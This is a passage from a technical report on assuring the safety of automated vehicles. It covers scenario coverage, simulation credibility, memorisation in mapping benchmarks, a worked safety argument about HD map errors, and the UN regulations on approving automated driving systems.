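Crash rates are averages over the conditions the fleet encountered. Scenario coverage measures how much of the ODD the developer has tested, and some approval rules now require evidence of it. To calculate it, the developer must first describe the ODD as a set of parameters, each with a range or a list of values.

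*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of software that detects stop signs. The paper lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign, which make 1,728 combinations. About 20 well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values at least once. A developer would add combinations known from expert judgment or crash records to be difficult, such as fog with a half-hidden sign in low light.

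If the developer has tested 1,500 of the 1,728 combinations, coverage is 87%, but the missing 228 might make up a thousandth of real driving or a tenth of it. The share of expected driving that the tested combinations represent is therefore also worth reporting. Each combination also needs enough runs. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1% in one combination takes about 300 runs without a failure, or 518,400 runs for all 1,728, which only simulation can provide.

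The parameter list can be incomplete. If the developer adds a parameter for whether the map shows the sign correctly, in the wrong place or not at all, the number of combinations triples to 5,184. Otherwise, the developer could report 100% coverage without ever testing a wrong map. Nothing in the standard ODD taxonomies would prompt the developer to add this parameter.

A sensible test programme for the altered junction would combine simulation, track tests and road driving. Simulation can vary the kerb's height and colour, the light, the car's speed and the state of the map over thousands of runs. Track tests with a few dozen real concrete kerbs can show whether the simulated sensors behave like real ones. Road driving shows how often each condition occurs and reveals conditions that nobody had thought to test.

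The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a type not yet listed. If the logs contain 10,000 unusual encounters and 40 types have occurred only once, that chance is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. This holds only if the next encounter comes from the same sort of driving as the others. In a new city the chance may be much higher, so the count of new types in the first weeks there is useful evidence of how different the city is.

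### When to believe a simulation

A simulation is credible for a particular use if its errors are too small to change the conclusion. Suppose the simulated sensors detect a 10-centimetre kerb at 15 metres, which under the earlier braking assumptions allows a speed of 39 km/h. If the real sensors detect it at 12 metres on a test track, the safe speed is only about 34 km/h. The developer has to correct the sensor model and repeat the comparison for other kerbs and light conditions. It also has to use the simulation only for conditions it has compared, because a match on dry kerbs at noon gives little reason to trust the simulation for wet kerbs at night.

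The behaviour of other road users is harder to check. Many tests replay recorded traffic, so the other vehicles do not react to the tested car. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, showed how little such a test can require of a planner. They used NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores a planned four-second path on recorded scenes, and replaced the planner's cameras with stored impressions from earlier drives past the same spot. The planner could know the road layout and how busy the place usually was, but not where any vehicle was at that moment.

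Without cameras, the planner scored 91.1 out of 100 using stored impressions, compared with 93.7 with working cameras. It scored 86.6 when an HD map replaced the stored impressions, and 72.9 with only the car's own motion and route command. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a planner responds to traffic. The gap was wider in RealEngine, a simulator that updates the scene after each of the car's actions, where the planner scored 72.3 without cameras and 88.2 with them. When the simulator inserted extra road users, the scores fell to 28.1 without cameras and 53.8 with them. A safety case that cites simulation should therefore explain whether the simulated traffic reacts and how long each run lasts.

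Simulation can also hide errors in a prebuilt map. Developers often build the simulated town from the HD map, because it already contains the lanes, kerbs and signs in a usable form. The simulated street then automatically matches the car's stored map. In a town built from the March survey, a million runs at the junction would all show an open lane running straight on. If the surveyors missed a low kerb, it would be missing from both the town and the car's map, and the car would appear to drive perfectly.

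The developer can avoid this by building the town from a separate source, such as a later lidar survey, or by altering the simulated street while leaving the car's map alone. Moving a kerb in the simulation tests how the car copes when its map doesn't match the street, but Lambert and Hays found that artificial changes tend to be easier to detect than real ones. Real examples are still scarce. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which presents a German dataset called KITScenes, sets aside scenes where the road changed after mapping, but one of these sets has only five recordings covering 0.7 kilometres.

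### Building the argument for a trained model

A trained model needs its own argument, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. The best-known method is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with the stop-sign detector:

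1. Scoping: engineers work out what the vehicle needs from the component. The detector has to find a sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. Requirements: they translate these needs into measures that suit machine learning. Here the detector must reach 0.90 on a standard accuracy score, and must keep to it in every listed condition of weather, light and damage.
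3. Data: they specify and collect data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divide it into sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: developers train many candidate models, record the reasons for their choices, and use the internal test set to select one.
5. Verification: the model faces data kept apart from its development, with extra difficult cases. Engineers also have to show that the test platform is similar enough to the vehicle. Mathematical proofs can sometimes show that small changes to an image will not change the result, but they do not yet scale to many industrial networks.
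6. Deployment: engineers install the model and show that it still meets its safety requirements as part of the whole vehicle.

The data stage of the worked example deals directly with transfer between places, because the images come from Germany and the vehicle will drive in Britain. Paterson and colleagues remove images of signs that British roads do not have, and add synthetic images because heavy rain is under-represented. The remaining German images still show streets where traffic keeps right, so most signs stand on the opposite side of the road from those in Britain, among different buildings and kerbs. The developer would still need verification images from British roads to show that these differences do not affect the model's performance.

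The 95% requirement has the same weakness as a fleet's average miss rate, because a detector could meet it and still never find one sign in 20. The requirement should therefore limit how many signs the detector never finds.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, the car industry's specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, covers similar ground and connects it to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its main addition on data is a life cycle for each dataset, in which developers write requirements for the dataset, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. They also analyse how faults in the data could make the vehicle unsafe. The qualities specified for datasets include representativeness, traceability and independence from one another. Maintenance is the most useful of these ideas for a car that relies on fixed knowledge, because street images go out of date just as maps do.

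### Networks that have memorised the test streets

Independence between datasets is harder to achieve than it appears. Online mapping networks, which draw the road layout from live sensor data, provide the best-documented failure. Researchers usually train and test them on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose creators kept separate drives for testing but recorded many of them on the same streets. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that 85.5% of the nuScenes test samples, and 41.9% of those in Argoverse 2, lay within five metres of a training sample. They divided the data again, by neighbourhood and then by city, and retrained the networks. The scores for two of the best networks, out of 100, fell as follows:

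| Network and dataset | Original division | Separate neighbourhoods | Separate cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2, nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| StreamMapNet, nuScenes | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
| MapTRv2, Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| StreamMapNet, Argoverse 2 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

In the original tests, a network could draw a side road that no camera could see, because it had learned that street in training. More data from the same places mostly improved this memorization. When Lilja and colleagues used four times as many nuScenes samples, MapTRv2's score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 when the training and test neighbourhoods were separate. Argoverse 2 covers over three times the area of nuScenes, which may partly explain why its scores dropped less when the locations were separated.

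A network may do worse in a new place because it has never been there or because the roads have unfamiliar shapes. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) separated these causes by comparing scenes near the training locations with distant scenes whose road shapes were equally familiar. MapTRv2's typical error was 25% larger in the distant scenes in nuScenes and 7% larger in Argoverse 2. Its errors were more closely related to how unfamiliar the road shapes were than to distance. A developer can therefore get some indication of how well a network will work in a new city before driving there, by measuring how closely the city's junctions resemble those in the training data.

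Some researchers now test outside the training areas. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) tests on separate regions and separate cities, and *MapLightning* (2026) uses Lilja's division by neighbourhood as its default. Scores also drop outside the training areas when a system adds aerial photographs to car sensor data. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports 90.1 inside those areas and 39.3 outside them at its longer range, though with only about 200 samples outside.

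Researchers agree less about whether memorised streets also inflate the scores of systems that plan the car's path. Löwens and colleagues trained a planner without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it there. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7, so they considered memorised places an unlikely explanation for high scores. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lay within four metres of a training scene, so they divided the scenes again with almost no overlap. On scenes that neither version of a planner had trained on, three planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower under the new division, and one without sensors scored 1.5 points lower.

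The pattern of the losses supports Poh and colleagues. The planner that lost most had a gap of 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed and 0.7 elsewhere. When Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test on recorded scenes, two other planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in other cities. Löwens and colleagues had used a newer version of NAVSIM that adds computer-generated views, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether memorised places affect scores on that version.

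Memorisation affects a safety case beyond test scores, because a network that has memorised a street contains a kind of map with no entries to inspect and no survey date. This may help the car on unchanged streets. But Poh and colleagues show a case in which networks trained at a place left out drivable road that was visible to the cameras but missing from the place's map labels. A network trained on the street in March could likewise draw the old lane at the altered junction in May.

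A detector that never receives the stored map can still learn the old streets in training, because its training labels often come from the same map. This weakens the protection it offers. The developer can check for the problem by comparing the detector's miss rates on changed streets where it trained and where it did not. If the rate is higher where it trained, the developer can train two detectors, each on half of the city, and use each only in the half it has never seen. Both would probably draw roads somewhat less accurately, but their errors would no longer come from having learned the old streets.

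## Writing the safety argument and reviewing it

By this point the developer has survey records, track tests, crash estimates and a fair idea of each one's weaknesses. An inspector cannot tell from these reports alone whether the car is safe enough in a particular district. Someone has to explain which report supports which claim, and why that support is enough.

### Two ways to write an argument down

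In the claims-argument-evidence form, the author writes out the reasoning for each step as a separate piece of text, between a claim and the evidence or smaller claims beneath it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, puts much the same content into a diagram. The rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, maintains. The diagram has six kinds of element:

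| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The car stops before an unmapped kerb |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argument over each way a map entry can become wrong |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Report on the kerb tests |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | List of the streets in the district |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Road crews do not work without a permit |
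| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the tests used 10-centimetre kerbs |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. The arrows cannot form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. A goal's context also applies to everything beneath the goal, so one vague definition near the top affects the whole diagram. A hollow diamond marks a goal the author has not yet supported. The 2021 edition added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for anything a challenge has defeated.

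In claims-argument-evidence, each step has a place for the reasons, whereas a GSN strategy only describes the step. SCSC advises that removing every strategy should leave the logic unchanged. This keeps diagrams tidy, but it also lets an author draw an arrow without writing down why the lower goals are enough to support the higher one. SCSC states that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true.

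### An argument about the map

The argument below concerns the map in one district, with illustrative figures. Written as a list, it would fit either form.

- Top claim: Errors in the stored map create no unreasonable risk in district X at release R.
  - Context: District X is 85 kilometres of named streets with 40,000 map entries. Release R is one numbered version of the software, models and map. Risk is unreasonable if map errors cause more than one injury crash in 10 million hours of driving.
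  - Reasoning: An entry can be wrong because it was wrong at release, because the street changed later, or because an update made it wrong. Claim 1 covers the release, claims 2 and 3 cover street changes, and claim 4 covers updates.
  - Side claim, not yet supported: A crash calculation that uses the limits in claims 1 to 4 meets the target.
  - Claim 1: The map was within tolerance at release.
    - Context: Lane edges are within 10 centimetres of their true positions, and no kerb, sign or signal is missing.
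    - Evidence: A verification survey checked 3,000 entries chosen at random and found none wrong, which supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000.
    - Defeater: The survey used the same processing software as the map, so both would contain any error the software made.
    - Defeater: A sample of map entries cannot reveal a sign that the map lacks.
    - Response: A surveyor measures 300 points with separate instruments and software, and two people list the signs on foot.
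  - Claim 2: The operator finds any lasting change to a street within 24 hours.
    - Evidence: The operator logged 40 changes in the past year, and works permits show that it found each within a day.
    - Defeater: The log came from the cars' own reports, so it could not include a change that no car detected.
    - Response: A new survey finds 43 changes, three of which no car had reported. The claim is false as it stands.
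  - Claim 3: A car that meets a change before the operator knows about it does not injure anyone.
    - Claim 3.1: Without using the map, the car detects a 10-centimetre kerb at 15 metres.
      - Evidence: The car missed none in 300 track runs, which supports a miss rate below 1%.
      - Defeater: Every test kerb was pale concrete on dark asphalt.
      - Response: The team repeats the runs with kerbs the colour of the road, half of them at night in rain.
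    - Claim 3.2: The car can stop within 15 metres.
      - Evidence: Its speed limit in the district is 30 km/h, from which it stops in about 14 metres on a wet road.
      - Defeater: Worn tyres could use up the remaining metre.
      - Response: The limit drops to 25 km/h in rain, which reduces the distance to about 10 metres.
    - Claim 3.3: The car obeys signs that its map lacks.
      - Evidence: Engineers deleted stop signs from the map and replayed 500 recorded approaches, and the software chose to stop every time.
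      - Defeater: The detector trained on those streets and may have learned where the signs stand.
      - Response: The team repeats the test on streets outside the training area.
  - Claim 4: No update makes the map more dangerous than it was before.
    - Evidence: Each update goes through the release checks, and a program confirms that nothing outside the edited area has changed.
    - Defeater: Staff skip the second check when an update is urgent.
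    - Response: Urgent updates can only add restrictions, such as closing a lane. An update that opens a lane or raises a speed limit waits for both checks.
    - Remaining doubt: Closing an open lane by mistake could leave a car stopped in traffic.

Even if claim 1 holds, up to about 40 of the 40,000 entries could be wrong, so claim 3 has to cover errors from the original survey as well as later changes.

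The shared software in claim 1 is easy to overlook, because 3,000 checks without an error looks like strong evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. For evidence e and claim c, they give this measure of its weight:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose the verification survey has a 95% chance of agreeing with a correct map and a 90% chance of agreeing with one that the software distorted. The measure is then 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, so the survey provides almost no evidence against that kind of error. If the surveyor with separate instruments has only a 5% chance of agreeing with a distorted map, the measure is 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend calculating such numbers, and consider "low", "medium" and "high" good enough for most purposes.

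Claim 2 fails, and the developer should mark it as defeated instead of quietly rewording it. The 40 changes that the cars found left the map wrong for at most 40 days in total, but the three unreported changes add 135 days if a quarterly survey finds each after about 45 days. The developer could restate claim 2 to include the quarterly survey, but the argument would then rely much more on claim 3, and for changes that the cars' monitors had already missed.

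*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a similar claim, that monitoring detects every new kind of cyber attack within a day. It assumes, for illustration, that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns how quickly the monitoring detects an attack, not whether it does. The method then allows the assessor to set the doubt aside. That would be a mistake in district X, where the cars never reported the three changes.

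### What the published frameworks add

Developers can draw on five sources of guidance to structure such an argument. These sources are in use or under discussion, and they help with different parts of the work.

| Framework | Main contribution | Use in the argument for district X |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Criteria for judging a safety case, with many prompts about things to consider | Finding causes of map error that the author overlooked |
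| Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework | A ready-made upper structure covering the organisation, the engineering and the operation | Checking that staff follow the rule on urgent updates |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation steps for the whole ADS | Linking the map claims to the vehicle's overall risk criteria |
| Assurance 2.0 | Strict reasoning steps, side claims and recorded defeaters | Exposing the unsupported crash calculation |
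| TU Braunschweig's structure | Ten requirements for what an argument has to contain | Giving outsiders the definitions they need to follow it |

UL 4600 is better suited to checking a safety argument than to building one. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* points out that the standard gives neither a process nor requirements for constructing the argument. Wagner and Carlan try to fill that gap with the Open Autonomy framework. Its top claim, that the autonomous driver is safe enough for its ODD, rests on the claims that the organisation has a sound safety culture, that its engineers followed rigorous methods, and that it deals properly with hazards that appear in operation. Wagner and Carlan published nine levels of the argument but not the templates for the documents beneath it. The 2024 version also left out cybersecurity, which claim 4 needs because an attacker could send the cars a false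 map.

ISO/TS 5083 covers more of the engineering than UL 4600. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an overarching specification that builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for vehicles with no driver to fall back on. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) says the specification also covers cybersecurity and monitoring after deployment, and recommends using it together with UL 4600.

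Assurance 2.0 is a stricter version of claims-argument-evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent one, dividing it into parts, calculating, and bringing in evidence. They want the lower claims to guarantee the claim above them wherever possible. In district X, the claims about release, street changes and updates guarantee the top claim only if a map error can have no other cause, which the author would have to support as a side claim.

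Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, object that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to divide a claim so that nothing is left out. They divide development into requirements, testing and post-deployment work, then examine each stage under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under the measurement heading, somebody could well have asked about the survey software. Using six headings for every stage makes the argument very large, so they use spreadsheet templates intended to feed an automated drawing tool.

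The Braunschweig researchers separate an argument about the vehicle from one about the organisation's processes, and add two more that explain the context to outsiders and how the authors dealt with uncertainty. Loba and colleagues test their approach on an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs on motorways and slip roads, and whose ODD excludes heavy snow. The top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves the ODD. The general pattern they start from supports this with two claims, that the truck determines the conditions correctly and that it recognises when they put it outside the ODD. The pattern doesn't cover what happens next, so they add a claim that the truck then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping safely. They conclude that engineers who find such a gap should correct the pattern as well as the individual argument.

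One of the truck's supporting claims is that it determines the type of road correctly. If the truck reads the road type from its map, a wrong entry could hide the exit, and the argument about the ODD would depend on the argument about the map. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, want developers to use experimental data, where possible, to support any claim that two failures are independent.

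### How a reviewer works

SCSC recommends reviewing an argument in a fixed order. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check its form, then check that the author has stated enough to judge it, and only then attack the reasoning. An audit of the evidence follows. There is little point in attacking an argument that nobody can follow. SCSC reports that reviewers often spend their time on "industrial archaeology", digging claims out of badly organised documents.

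The context statements should be reviewed early because everything below them in the argument depends on them. SCSC lists words that mean almost nothing until the author defines them, including "appropriate", "normal" and "timely". In the argument for district X, the word to question is "lasting" in claim 2, which excludes temporary roadworks. Lambert and Hays considered these far more frequent than permanent changes, and no other claim covers how soon the operator finds them. Authors also put claims in context boxes, where nobody expects evidence for them. SCSC gives the example of "System has no common mode failures", which should at least appear as an assumption. A context box stating that the verification survey was independent would be the same mistake in the argument for district X.

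Assumptions that nobody wrote down are harder to find. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the car-industry consortium MISRA, explains why road transport has so many. Vehicle makers, highway authorities and other organisations each assume things about the others' work, and no organisation is responsible for checking that these assumptions fit together. The whole could therefore be unsafe even if every part met its own claim. MISRA recommends that each organisation document its significant assumptions about the rest. In district X, the evidence for claim 2 uses works permits to date each change, which assumes that crews record the dates accurately. The developer should ask the highway authority whether they do.

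A reviewer who follows the map from the office to the car will also find a missing claim. Claim 1 covers the file that the surveyors checked, and claim 4 covers later updates, but no claim states that the cars are running the file that passed. Bloomfield and Rushby's software testing example includes the equivalent claim, that the tested software is the actual software. The developer could support the missing claim with a log of each car's map fingerprint.

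The most productive question is usually what would prove a claim false, because it tells the reviewer where to look.

| Claim | What would prove it false | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Map within tolerance | One missing stop sign | Junctions that the reviewer picks and visits |
| 2. Changes found in 24 hours | A change that no car reported | Permits, dated street photographs, residents' complaints |
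| 3.1. Kerb detection | A kerb that the car missed at 15 metres | Raw track logs, including runs that the team abandoned |
| 3.3. New signs obeyed | A car that passed a new sign without stopping | Safety drivers' notes and police reports |
| 4. Updates do no harm | An update that staff had to withdraw | The full release history |

The reviewer also has to ask how the team obtained each good result. Bloomfield and Rushby note that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if earlier failures are ignored. If the surveyors drew several samples of 3,000 entries and reported only the one with no errors, the result would mean very little. Test results from an earlier release need a separate argument that they still apply, since a change to the detector could make claim 3.1 false. The reviewer should also consider narrow margins. The single spare metre in claim 3.2 is an example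 of what SCSC calls weak robustness.

Such reviews are already common. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The methods they mentioned most were peer review, defeaters and comparison with checklists. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may be more familiar with defeaters than engineers in general. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters drawn from public safety cases. A reviewer could use the classification as a list of prompts, though its value to users is still untested.

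The assessor's independence needs checking too. It depends on whether the assessor helped to write the argument, can obtain raw data without the author's permission, chooses which junctions to visit, and can stop the release. It also depends on who decides whether the assessor gets more work. A job title or a separate company name is weak evidence of independence. Wagner and Carlan report that their company, Edge Case Research, independently reviewed the safety case framework of Uber's self-driving unit before Uber published it. The company also helps developers to build safety cases and offers them software for this. The two roles are compatible if different people fill them for a given client, but an outsider would want to know whether they did.

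### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases, which is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to discount evidence that it isn't. She argued that safety engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, because its designers are already convinced that it is safe.

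Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, and much of Assurance 2.0 is a response to it. Authors must record defeaters as they go, and a separate team can write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. For district X, the developer could give such a team a car and two weeks to find the street where the map is most dangerous. The team's task is realistic because a countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Using such a team answers much of Leveson's objection if managers reward it for finding problems. It is less clear whether the team finds more faults than ordinary review would. Diemert and colleagues cite several reports of engineers using defeaters against bias on real systems, but their interviews measure the method's popularity rather than its effectiveness.

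The second criticism comes from Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the Nimrod crash. He found that the people who prepared the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated their work as documenting a known fact. Many hazards remained open or unclassified when the contractors presented the task as complete. Haddon-Cave also criticised GSN, because a diagram that starts from "the system is acceptably safe" can encourage people to fill in the boxes beneath it, and because some consultants' charts had grown so large that they became an end in themselves.

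Developing the argument along with the system, as Loba and colleagues advise, removes part of this danger. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended calling them risk cases and making them short, easy to understand and written in-house. A one-page list like the one for district X is closer to this than a wall chart, but people can be as complacent when writing a short argument as a long one. The useful test is whether writing the argument changed anything. For district X, it led to a lower speed limit in rain, a restriction on urgent updates and the discovery of three unreported changes.

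Several methods assign a confidence number to each piece of evidence and combine these numbers into one figure for the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such proposals and showed, by altering the original examples, that all of them can give implausible results. Many practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed were also wary of such methods.

The argument for district X shows how this happens. If an engineer is 95% confident in each of the six claims that rest directly on evidence, and the claims are independent, multiplying gives 74% confidence in the top claim. A more cautious rule, which adds up the doubts, gives at least 70%. Now suppose the author splits claim 4 into two claims, again with 95% confidence in each. The product falls to 70%, although nothing about the car or the evidence has changed. Counting defeaters works no better.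 If every response except the one to claim 2 succeeds, the author has dealt with six defeaters out of seven. Adding 20 trivial defeaters and answering them would improve that score, but the three changes that no car reported would remain unanswered.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) accepts that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats methods for calculating confidence as a research topic, and expects engineers in many situations to judge instead whether any significant doubt remains. A measured result such as no misses in 300 runs has a definite statistical meaning, but "90% confident that we have thought of everything" does not. A safety case should therefore give measured rates as numbers and state its remaining doubts in words.

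The objection about secrecy has the weakest reply. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, developers often publish safety reports that only imply their argument. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, published a structured argument without the evidence for its claims. Wagner and Carlan say that safety should not be a competitive advantage, and invite readers to send in defeaters, meaning reasons the argument might fail. Readers can challenge the general structure this way, but not a claim about a particular car in a particular city.

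Developers have some good reasons to withhold evidence. Test logs can reveal trade secrets, and a list of places where the detector fails would help an attacker. Fear of liability may be a less admirable reason. Loba and colleagues describe the safety argument as a company's defence against liability, but a defeater that engineers recorded and never answered could become evidence against the company in court. Its lawyers therefore have a motive to discourage engineers from writing the notes that make the argument useful.

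An independent assessor or a regulator with access to the evidence can make up for part of this. A developer could also publish its claims, its definitions, the defeaters it considered and the ones it left open, while keeping the logs private. Residents of district X would then learn that the operator had missed three street changes in a year, and could judge whether 25 km/h in the rain was slow enough.

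## Evidence for approval under UN, EU, British and Chinese rules

A regulator can ask for test logs that a developer keeps from the public, and where type approval applies, it can refuse permission to sell the vehicle. Governments have recently written rules for approving driverless vehicles, and most of these rules make the safety case central. Suppose the developer of the car in district X applies for approval under each set of rules and includes the argument about the car's map in its application.

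### The UN texts and their legal force

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body known as WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for ADSs. Their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to write it into its own law. A country that finds it cannot do so must tell WP.29 why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

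Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no authority can grant an approval under it. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months, by around 30 January 2027. It would take effect on the day of its adoption, although a country can accept it and still give notice that it will not apply it from that date.

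WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, has drafted a guidance document to go with both texts. GRVA sent it to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation may therefore apply for several weeks before its guidance is final. The draft explains terms and gives examples of evidence, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it adds no obligations.

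### Auditing the maker

A safety management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control risk. The UN rules require makers to have one that covers the ADS's whole life, and UN News reports that it must be audited. Under Regulation 185, the reviewer is the type-approval authority or a technical service it appoints. Under the GTR, the reviewer depends on the country.

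How much an audit reveals will depend on the guidance. Working papers of July 2026 proposed narrowing it, according to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs. One would replace a phrase about "effective communication channels" with wording about whether channels exist. Another would replace the expectation that companies actively develop their staff's competence with a check that they have and maintain training plans.

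Such an audit could pass a company where notices of roadworks arrive in a mailbox that nobody reads. The auditor would learn more by using the highway authority's records to choose a street that changed in the past year, then tracing that change through the company until the corrected map reached the cars. In district X, this could have revealed one of the three changes that no car had reported.

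Makers may have to go through audits of their management systems more than once. The UN has left the question of whether countries should recognise each other's audits to the next phase of its work.

### What counts as safe enough

The maker also submits a safety case. Regulation 185's general concept is safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in the British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft GTR set no single performance figure. Proposed guidance leaves makers to explain how they determine and apply the comparison, and does not presume that any approach is better than another, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

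The choice of approach makes a large difference for map errors. In the earlier calculation, the weaker monitor and monthly map refresh gave 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour from changed streets, or about 0.67 crashes per million miles at 30 km/h. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a car with few other crashes would compare well with them even if every map-related crash injured somebody.

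A maker could instead compare what the car and a careful driver would do in the same situation. A careful driver who reaches the altered junction in daylight sees the new kerb and steers round it, so a car that hits the kerb has clearly done worse. An assessor should ask for both comparisons.

### Where the map enters the file

The assessor first sees the map in the maker's description of the system, which must identify the components and functions that matter for compliance. Proposed guidance on that requirement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, gives map data and satellite positioning as examples of what the ADS may share with the vehicle's other systems. Makers may include information from outside the vehicle if they use it to meet any requirement. In district X, the description would include the works permits, because the evidence for claim 2, on finding changes within 24 hours, depends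 on them.

The effect of a wrong map entry on approval follows from the ADS's general duties to avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects, obey traffic law and fall back safely. These duties apply whether or not the map is right, so a maker could not excuse a kerb strike in May by showing that the map was accurate in March.

The safety case also has to describe how the ADS responds to failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to the GTR text proposed two weeks before the vote mentioned fallback operation, redundancy and diverse systems in this context. However, an outdated map is probably not a failure in this sense, just as it is not a malfunction under ISO 26262. A maker that analyses the map only as a possible source of failures will cover a corrupted file but miss a junction that has changed since it was mapped.

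The ODD has its own paragraph in the safety case. In April 2026 WMG, a research department of the University of Warwick, proposed that the guidance should recognise dependencies between ODD attributes and between their values (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). For example, the speed limit in district X drops from 30 to 25 km/h in rain. WMG also proposed adding traffic density and types of moving element to a phrase about "no new behaviours" in the same paragraph (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

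These headings are reasonable for comparing a new district with one the safety case already covers. But a developer could truthfully answer "nothing new" under each of them even if a different survey company had mapped the new district with different software, so an assessor who wants to know about the map will have to ask.

### Testing by the maker and by the assessor

Makers are expected to use simulation, track tests and road tests. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators will audit the maker's scenario analysis to ensure that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, which is a looser requirement than numerical coverage of an ODD. An outdated map is certainly one of these conditions. At the rate that Lambert and Hays estimated for Argo AI's fleet, a car travelling at 30 km/h would encounter one about every 18 hours.

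A maker that uses simulation has to show that its tools are credible for that use. The amendments proposed in June 2026 would require makers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A developer that built its simulated town from the car's own HD map should list that as a limitation.

The assessor checks the maker's results with confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an April 2026 European Commission paper, the test scenarios depend on the ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may also consider the system description and the safety claims. The tests can be virtual, and can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

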